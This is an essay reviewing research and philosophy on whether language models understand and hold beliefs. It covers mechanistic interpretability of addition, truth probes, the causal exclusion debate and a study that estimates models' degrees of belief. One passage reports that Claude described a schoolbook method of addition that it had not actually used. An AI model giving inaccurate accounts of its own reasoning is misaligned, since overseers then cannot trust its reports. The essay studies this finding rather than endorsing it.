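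The method treats numbers as angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. To add the numbers, we add the angles, and anything over 360° wraps round automatically. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them using two formulas from school trigonometry:

- cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
- sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

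For 9 + 5, the cosine and sine of 270° are 0 and −1, and those of 150° are about −0.87 and 0.5. The formulas give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of about 0.87, which belong to an angle of 60°, or 2 o'clock.

The network then gives each possible answer a score, which is the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The correct answer, 2, scores 1, because the angle is zero. On the opposite side of the clock, 8 scores −1. But 3 scores 0.87, and on a clock with 113 hours, an answer that is wrong by one would score 0.998, which is too close to 1. The network solves this by using five clocks at once, on which each step takes the hand 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as far round. For the sum a + b, the score of a possible answer c is roughly the total of

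cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for those five values of k. The correct answer scores 1 on every clock, or 5 in total if all the clocks count equally. An answer that is wrong by one then scores about −2.

Nanda and colleagues tested this by removing frequencies from the network's scores. Removing any one of the five made the network do much worse, while removing everything except those five made it do slightly better. So the formula describes what the network relies on, not just a pattern that happens to fit its answers. However, other researchers found that networks can learn a different algorithm for the same sums, nicknamed "pizza", or several algorithms in parallel, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024).

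Beckmann and Queloz think the network has principled understanding, because it replaced thousands of separate facts with one procedure that also covers new cases. The experiment certainly shows that a network trained only to predict the next token can do more than store examples and match them. It is less clear whether the network understands addition. A slide rule uses one principle, that of logarithms, to multiply any numbers by adding lengths, yet nobody thinks it grasps that principle. Unlike the slide rule, which somebody had to design, the network arrived at its procedure through training. But, like the user of Levesque's disguised adding book, the network can't apply its method to counting apples, and it would need more training to add on a clock with 114 hours.

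Beckmann and Queloz partly allow for this. They call the network's understanding "crystallized" because the procedure stays fixed once training ends, and contrast it with the "fluid" understanding needed to find a new principle for a new kind of problem. They think language models are weaker at fluid understanding. Training also doesn't always lead to the more general principle. Vafa and colleagues' network, for example, predicted orbits without learning Newton's law.

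### How Claude added 36 and 59

Commercial language models are far too large to work out in this way. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion to the study by Lindsey and colleagues, describes a way to examine them piece by piece. Researchers train a "replacement model" that imitates parts of the original using features that are easier to interpret, 30 million of them for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trace which features activate which others as the replacement model answers a particular prompt, then check the result by altering those features in the original.

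Lindsey and colleagues found that the model added 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimated the sum by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60, which gave a result near 92. The other path dealt only with the last digits. It used a memorised table of one-digit sums, as most people do, to establish that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

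The model used the same table even when nobody had asked it to add. In a list of scientific references, it had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of *Polymer*. The journal's publication year is 1959 plus the volume number. The feature for adding 6 and 9 became active, and the model correctly predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. So the model could apply the same piece of arithmetic in very different settings. The researchers couldn't yet explain how it detected that a reference required addition.

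When asked how it had reached 95, the model gave the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1 and then add the tens. But the researchers traced the calculation again and found the same two paths. The model's account was right about looking up 6 + 9 but wrong about the rest. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process that adjusted its weights.

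A model's account of its own method is therefore weak evidence of how it reached an answer. But the model may still understand addition. Cyclists can stay upright without being able to explain how, and we would think a shopkeeper had a good feel for numbers if she estimated that a bill came to a little over 90, then noticed that it must end in 5. The model could add, and it could also explain a correct method that it hadn't used, but these two abilities seem to be unconnected.

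Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The examples they chose to publish were successes. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is now two years old, and the leading models of 2026 are so much more capable that they may well add numbers in some other way.

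### Good methods mixed with bad ones

Language models seem to normally use several methods in parallel. When Claude was asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, it used one path that favoured sports in general and another that led from his name to basketball. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms, and compare a language model to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone.

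Language models, like people, sometimes let an argument's content affect their judgment of whether it is valid. In 2025 researchers found a mechanism in the models that correctly follows an argument's logical form, but other mechanisms that respond to its content can override it. If all apples are edible fruits and all edible fruits are fruits, the models readily accept that all apples are fruits. They are less likely to accept an equally valid argument whose premises are that all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions.

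Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment by Merullo and colleagues, who separated the weights that matter for many inputs from those that matter for only a few. When they removed the more specialised weights, the model largely stopped reciting memorised text and answering factual questions from memory, but it could still reason logically and answer questions about a text it was given. This suggests that memorised answers and general methods are at least partly separate inside a model.

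Beckmann and Queloz conclude that language models have some understanding, but that we shouldn't trust them as we would trust a person who gave the same answers, because good answers don't show which mechanism produced them. They add that people can override their shortcuts and look for simpler explanations that unify more facts. This contrast between people and models may be too sharp, since many people seldom do this, and a model that writes out its reasoning can reconsider its first answer. Their evidence supports judging understanding one task at a time, but it also complicates that approach, because a model may use a general method and a shortcut on the same question.

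### Representing a truth and believing it

Researchers have also used probes to look for belief. They give a model true statements, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", and false ones, such as "Russia is smaller than Hungary", and train a probe to use the model's activations to tell the two kinds apart. If the probe also works on new statements, the model may represent whether a statement is true.

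One such probe, from 2023, was trained on affirmative sentences and failed on negated ones. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, report later work that suggests why. Large models seem to have one direction for truth in general and another that also depends on whether the sentence is negated. Suppose this second direction separates true affirmative and false negated sentences from false affirmative and true negated ones. A probe that used only this direction would be right about every affirmative sentence and wrong about every negated one. Researchers can avoid the problem by training probes on both kinds of sentence. The early failure therefore shows how easily a probe can pick up something that only coincides with truth in its training examples, not that models fail to represent truth.

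Friedman and Duede think the problem is more fundamental. A probe trained to detect truth might instead detect what most people think or what experts endorse, since these nearly always match the labels. Even a probe that detected what the model treats as true couldn't distinguish belief from acceptance. To accept something, in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, is to act on it whether or not one believes it. A defence lawyer may assume in court that her client is innocent, but not rely on that assumption when deciding whether to lend him money. Beliefs respond to evidence and change little between settings, while what we accept varies with what is at stake. Since both affect what we say and do, a probe used on the lawyer's brain only in court might give the same result whether or not she believed her client was innocent.

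Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to start from behaviour in many different settings. In an example they borrow from neuroscience, nobody who studied only an ostrich feather would discover that birds fly. They are right that a probe tested on a list of isolated sentences can't separate belief from acceptance. But varying the setting can also make probes more useful. Suppose we ask a model to write an essay as somebody who thinks the Earth is flat. It would write that the Earth is flat, so its behaviour alone would be misleading. If a well-tested truth probe still marked the statement as false while the model was writing it, and suppressing the internal state it detected made the model less likely to correct the claim afterwards, we would have some evidence that the model had only accepted the idea for the sake of the essay.

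## What an attribution adds once the mechanism is known

Researchers have traced only some of the steps by which large language models reach their answers, but suppose they had traced every step behind one answer. Somebody asks a model how many apples Tom has left if he starts with 13, eats 3 and gives half of the rest to his sister. The model answers "5", and a log records every multiplication and addition that led to this answer. We might still say that the model answered correctly because it understood the question, where understanding means being able to use what one knows, or grasping how things connect. People disagree about whether this explanation adds anything to the log, or even conflicts with it.

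### The exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that if physical causes are enough to produce what we do, it is hard to see what is left for mental causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) calls this the exclusion problem. Applied to the apples, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The operations in the log were enough to produce the answer.
2. The model's understanding of the question, if it had any, was distinct from those operations.
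3. If one cause is enough to produce an event, nothing distinct from it also causes the event, unless the event has two independent causes, as when two stones hit a window at the same moment and either would have broken it.
4. The answer did not have two independent causes.
5. So the model's understanding did not cause the answer.

Defenders of the argument about people support its first premise by pointing out that physicists have never needed mental causes to explain a physical event. With a model, we can check the premise directly by rerunning the same operations with the same random draws. The fourth premise is plausible because it would be an extraordinary coincidence if two separate causes produced the same answer every time. Kim applied the same reasoning to explanation. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* quotes his view that there can be "at most one complete and independent causal explanation"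 of any single event, so if the log is that explanation, the attribution can't be a second one.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that the model lacked understanding, because a model might understand a question without that understanding having any effect.

The argument also applies beyond mental properties, to any property that different physical arrangements can produce, including those that biologists and geologists study. It even applies to the multiplications in the log, since two chips of different designs could do the same multiplications with different patterns of voltage. If the voltages are enough to put "5" on the screen, then by the same reasoning the multiplications didn't cause the answer either. A programmer would also be wrong to say that a program crashed because it divided by zero. So a deflationist can't use the argument to replace understanding with arithmetic,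 because it would rule out the arithmetic as a cause too. Some philosophers conclude that the argument must contain a mistake. Others reply that we still need to explain how anything above the level of physics can be a cause.

The weakest point is the idea that the two causes would have to be independent. The two stones are independent because either could have broken the window without the other. But if understanding consists in having the right abilities or the right internal organisation, we couldn't remove the model's understanding without changing any of its operations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example. When Gus steps on Lilian's toe, both Gus and his foot hurt her, but nobody thinks they are rival causes.

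The argument is still a problem for anyone who thinks understanding is something extra, such as a conscious grasp that could be missing even if every operation stayed the same. If the log is complete, that kind of understanding makes no difference to what the model writes.

### Money and jade

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, argued that the laws of sciences other than physics need not all turn out to be laws of physics. His example was Gresham's law, which is roughly that people spend bad money and keep good money. Every exchange of money is a physical event, but some involve strings of shell beads, some dollar bills and others a signature on a cheque, so a physical description of all of them would be a long list of things with nothing interesting in common. Economists can state the law only because they group these events as exchanges of money.

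Fodor thought psychology was probably like economics in this way, partly because it seemed increasingly likely to him that computers, which have no neurons, could share some of our psychology. If so, a true generalisation about everything that understands would cover people and machines that have little in common physically.

On this view, "it answered correctly because it understood the question" treats the answer as an instance of a generalisation, for example that anyone who understands the question would also get it right if it were about pears instead of apples. The log of one answer doesn't contain that generalisation. Fodor expected such generalisations to have exceptions, and thought a lower-level science would explain the exceptions. So even if we keep the attribution, we need the mechanism to explain failures such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry".

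But the generalisation has to be true of both people and machines. Kim's example of a group that doesn't support generalisations is jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument* (Rumana, 2025) explains that they share some properties, such as the way they scatter green light. Kim thought that samples of one still don't support conclusions about the other, because they are different kinds of thing with different causal powers.

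Understanding might turn out to be like jade, a single name for two different minerals. Someone who can explain a rhyme scheme can usually also pick a word that rhymes, but GPT-4o, as we saw, explained the scheme and failed to pick a rhyming word. Saying that a model understood is useful only if what we know about people who understand also holds for the model. Otherwise the word will mislead us, however much the model's answers sound like a person's.

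### A pigeon and a red target

The philosopher Stephen Yablo replied to the exclusion argument with an example about a pigeon, which James Woodward describes in *Proportionality* (2021), a post on The Brains Blog. Sophie the pigeon has been trained to peck at red targets and nothing else. She sees a scarlet target and pecks it. Its being scarlet was enough to make her peck, but she would have pecked at any other shade of red. Yablo thinks the cause was the target's being red, because that is better proportioned to the effect than its being scarlet, which is too specific, or its being coloured, which is too general.

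Yablo makes this idea more precise in *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, where one possible cause "screens off" another if the effect would still have happened with the first and without the second. The target's being red screens off its being scarlet, because Sophie would still have pecked if it had been red but not scarlet. A cause should screen off anything more specific that includes it, and nothing less specific should screen it off.

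Suppose the model would also have answered correctly if the question had been about pears. Its activations would have been different, so the exact activations in the log are like the scarlet in that they were enough to produce the answer but more specific than necessary. The model's understanding of the question may be like the red. Or perhaps the model recognised a familiar type of textbook problem, and would have failed if the question had mentioned the sister before the eating. In that case, recognising the problem type explains the answer better than understanding does. To find out, we have to change the question and see what the model does, as with any other test of understanding.

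On Woodward's account, one thing causes another if intervening to change the first would change the second. We can describe a dependence that doesn't exist, as when we say that any coloured target would make Sophie peck, or leave out one that does, as when we mention only scarlet. Unlike Yablo, Woodward thinks a causal claim can leave out a dependence and still be true. He agrees with Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober, who give an example in which one quantity determines another, and the second is 6 whether the first is 3 or 22. It can be true that the value 3 caused the value 6, even though 22 would have done so too.

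If Woodward is right, the log and the attribution of understanding can both be true. The log records how the model produced this answer, while the attribution implies something about which other versions of the question the model would have got right, and that it would probably have failed this one if it had not understood.

Nobody can change a model's understanding while holding every activation fixed, just as nobody can cool a gas while every molecule keeps its speed. A critic therefore can't use that test to argue that understanding makes no difference to the answer. *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (Woodward, 2011) considers what to hold fixed when testing a causal claim, and allows that a property can be a cause even if it depends on lower-level properties without being identical to them. Researchers can instead suppress a model's features for Texas and see whether it still answers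 "Austin".

A bigger difficulty for the attribution is that, by Woodward's standard, the best explanation seems to be the one that includes every dependence. For a language model, that is the full set of weights, which determine how it would respond to every possible question. Woodward has answered a similar point about physics by saying that nobody has such a complete explanation. But a language model's developers do have the weights. *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* argues more generally that anyone who wants to save mental causes from exclusion shouldn't rely on proportionality. The case for the attribution then has to be that people can use it to work out what a model will do without the enormous calculation they would need to get this from the weights.

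### Why "understood" may explain more than "believed"

Yablo also asks why we sometimes explain an action by what a person knows instead of what they believe. In an example he borrows from Timothy Williamson, a man keeps digging in a mine because he knows it contains gold. Knowledge explains his persistence better than true belief would. Suppose he only believed it, because somebody had told him that there was gold in one particular spot, and the gold was really somewhere else in the mine. His belief would be true, but he would probably give it up and stop digging when he found nothing in that spot.

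In another of Yablo's examples, he wins a game show because most of his beliefs about snack food are correct. He would also have won if the host had asked other questions about snacks, so a list of the beliefs behind his actual answers, such as that salty snacks make people thirsty, would be too specific an explanation.

These examples show what "understood" can add to "believed". A model that has stored the answer to this puzzle may believe, in whatever sense it believes anything, that Tom has five apples left. If it understands the question, we should also expect it to keep its answer when a user wrongly insists on six, and to change its answer when Tom eats five apples instead of three. Both explanations predict "5", but only understanding leads us to expect the other two behaviors. Even with the log, we still need to know which explanation is right.

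### A sketch with parts missing

Another answer to Kim is that there is only one explanation, which we can give in more or less detail. Psychologists often explain an ability by dividing it into simpler abilities, which philosophers call functional analysis. To understand the question about apples, for example, a person or machine might need to keep track of how many apples Tom has, work out what "the rest" refers to, and halve a number. Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, argue that a functional analysis is a sketch of a mechanism that leaves out some facts about its structure, and that it becomes a full mechanistic explanation once somebody fills these in. Piccinini writes in *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, a post on The Brains Blog, that psychologists and neuroscientists describe aspects of the same mechanisms.

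On this view, "because it understood the question" is a very rough sketch. It is compatible with the log, but it could be wrong, because researchers might look for the part that keeps track of the apples and find a stored answer instead. If they find all the right parts, they can replace the sketch with a better description.

Rumana defends this view for explanations of single events, but thinks it fails for two other kinds. When we explain why a whole class of things behaves the same way, we may have to leave out the parts, because they differ from one case to another. We can also leave them out when we explain why one thing happened rather than another. In an experiment Saul Sternberg published in 1969, people saw a list of numbers and, after a delay, had to say whether a given number had been on it. They took equally long whether or not it had been. Sternberg inferred that people check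 the whole list before they answer. If they stopped as soon as they found the number, they would answer faster when it was there. This explains why the times were equal rather than different, even if we don't know which neurons did the checking.

We can explain why the model answered "5" rather than "10" by saying that it took account of the apples Tom gave away. A complete log would also include everything else that affected the output, most of which has nothing to do with why the answer wasn't "10".

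Rumana herself argues that functional analysis may differ from mechanistic explanation because it also depends on a task, if what counts as a good response doesn't depend on the mechanism that performs the task. We can see from the log that the model wrote "5", but we need the facts about Tom's apples to know that five is correct. But we can use arithmetic to explain why the answer is correct, without deciding whether the model understood anything.

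### One number behind sixteen answers

These replies show how an attribution could explain something that the log doesn't make clear, but they don't show that attributions to language models do so. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested this for belief. If a model has a degree of belief about something, we should be able to estimate it from some of the model's answers and use that estimate to predict the others.

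They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the models read details about a patient, such as age, weight and medical history, and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, they read part of a game of Werewolf, in which some players have a secret role, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, they judged which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

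The researchers asked 16 questions about each case. One asked for a probability and two asked for a similar judgement on a five-point scale. The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these gave no further instructions, and the rest came in four groups of three. For example, the model might have to:

- screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 10%;
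- decide on a bet that wins 9 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise;
- decide on screening when missing a sick patient is nine times as bad as screening a healthy one.

Somebody who wanted the best average result would answer "yes" to all three whenever the probability was above 10%. The other groups used 5%, 20% and 33.3%.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number between 0 and 1, called z, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. They interpreted z as the model's degree of belief that, for instance, the patient had the disease. For each yes-or-no question, they used the formula

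logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β × logit(z)

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. The researchers estimated α and β for each question from part of the data, and required β to be positive so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. They needed a simple formula because a complicated enough one could encode any behaviour in a single number.

Suppose α and β in the formula are such that a model is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no" when z is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If z is 20%, the odds are 1 to 4, which is 2.25 times as high. If β is 1, the odds of "yes" are then 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%. If β is 4, we raise 2.25 to the fourth power, which gives odds of about 26 to 1, or 96%. The larger β is, the more sharply the model switches from "no" to "yes" as its belief passes 10%.

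The researchers tested the formula on cases they hadn't used to fit it. They estimated z from the three judgements of probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the same in reverse. They measured success by concordance, which is how often the prediction puts two cases with different answers in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. For the strongest models, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60–90% of the variation in the answers. The weaker models scored much lower. Their answers tended to change in the right direction as z rose, but only loosely, while the strongest models came closer to switching at a definite threshold. Using two numbers for each case instead of one did not improve the predictions.

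In a harder test, the researchers fitted one formula to two of the three kinds of instruction, such as thresholds and costs, and used it to predict the answers to the third. They also fitted it to two domains and tested it on the third. The predictions stayed accurate for the strongest models but became much worse for the weaker ones. The weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision worded differently, a difference that largely disappeared in the strongest models. For these decisions, Goldstein and Levinstein's worry about small changes of wording applies mainly to weaker models.

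For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive success of all the other answers combined. So asking the model how likely something is gives us most of what the formula needs.

The researchers also checked whether z belongs to a model or to a particular conversation. They had two models write out their reasoning about a case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. So a model's beliefs seem to depend on what it has just written as well as on its weights.

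Smolin and Wilder conclude that it is useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs. They accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models' states are really beliefs.

### A calculator that would also pass

A simple risk calculator for kidney disease adds points for age, diabetes and high blood pressure, then converts the total into a probability. Suppose a programmer adds a few lines of code to compare this probability with the threshold in each question. The probability would then determine all 16 answers, so we could use it to predict each one without error. We couldn't work out the exact probability from the answers, only whether it was below 5%, between 5% and 10%, and so on, but that is enough to put most pairs of patients in the right order. In the kidney domain, then, the calculator would pass the main test at least as well as the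 best language models.

The calculator could pass the test without being accurate. It would pass even if it based its number on the last digit of the patient's daily sodium intake, because the test compares its answers with each other and not with the patient's health. The researchers also checked whether a model's decisions carried information about the truth that z lacked. The sodium calculator would pass this check too, since its decisions would carry hardly any such information.

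Friedman and Duede describe Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein's earlier proposal that a state counts as a belief only if it is generally accurate, fits with the system's other states, works in the same way across subjects and guides behaviour. Smolin and Wilder's results are good evidence that the strongest models have states that fit together and guide behaviour. The sodium calculator meets those two conditions to some extent, but not the accuracy condition.

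Neither calculator understands kidney disease. Suppose we use the better one to find out whether treating a patient's high blood pressure would protect her kidneys. We can change "yes" to "no" in the entry for blood pressure, and the risk will fall. But the calculator would give the same result if high blood pressure were only a symptom of kidney disease, in which case treating it might not help. Someone who understood the disease would know that these situations differ. Since a system can pass the test without this understanding, the results support the claim that strong models have coherent states that resemble beliefs, but not that they understand what the beliefs are about.

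A language model differs from the calculator in ways that matter for understanding. The calculator's programmer worked out that a bet at 9 to 1 corresponds to a threshold of 10%, whereas the language model had to work this out from the words. This is some evidence that the strongest models grasp how probabilities, costs and bets are connected. A simple points system also could not judge who is lying in a game of Werewolf. But the evidence in both cases comes from how hard it is to reach sensible answers, not from the fact that one number predicts them.

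### When we could do without the attribution

We don't need to say that the risk calculator believes anything, because its scoring formula predicts every answer for every patient and is no harder to use than an estimate of what the calculator believes. In general, we can explain a machine without an attribution when we have a mechanistic description that predicts its behaviour as well as the attribution does, over as many new cases, with similar effort. The small network that adds numbers on a clock also meets this condition, because the formula for its five clocks predicts its answer to any sum.

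The log of the answer about apples covers only one case, so we can't use it to predict others. The model's weights cover every case, but we would have to run the model again for each new wording. If we know that a strong model's degree of belief in a claim is about 20%, we can predict how it will respond to many bets that nobody has offered it yet. As researchers find shorter descriptions of what the weights do, an attribution that is useful now may become unnecessary.

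To replace "it understood the question", a mechanistic description would have to predict a set of related decisions and also whether the model would notice a mistake, explain its answer to a child, or cope with a version of the question nobody had thought of. No such description exists yet for a large language model.

If researchers found a mechanistic explanation, what we should conclude would depend on what it described. Suppose they found a state in the model that tracked the patient's risk, and a procedure that compared that state with whatever threshold a question implied. We could then predict the model's decisions without using the word "believes", but the researchers would have found something very like what the word described. They might instead find 16 separate shortcuts that happened to agree about the patients in the experiment. We could then predict which new questions would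 make the shortcuts disagree, and on those questions we would have been wrong to rely on a single belief.
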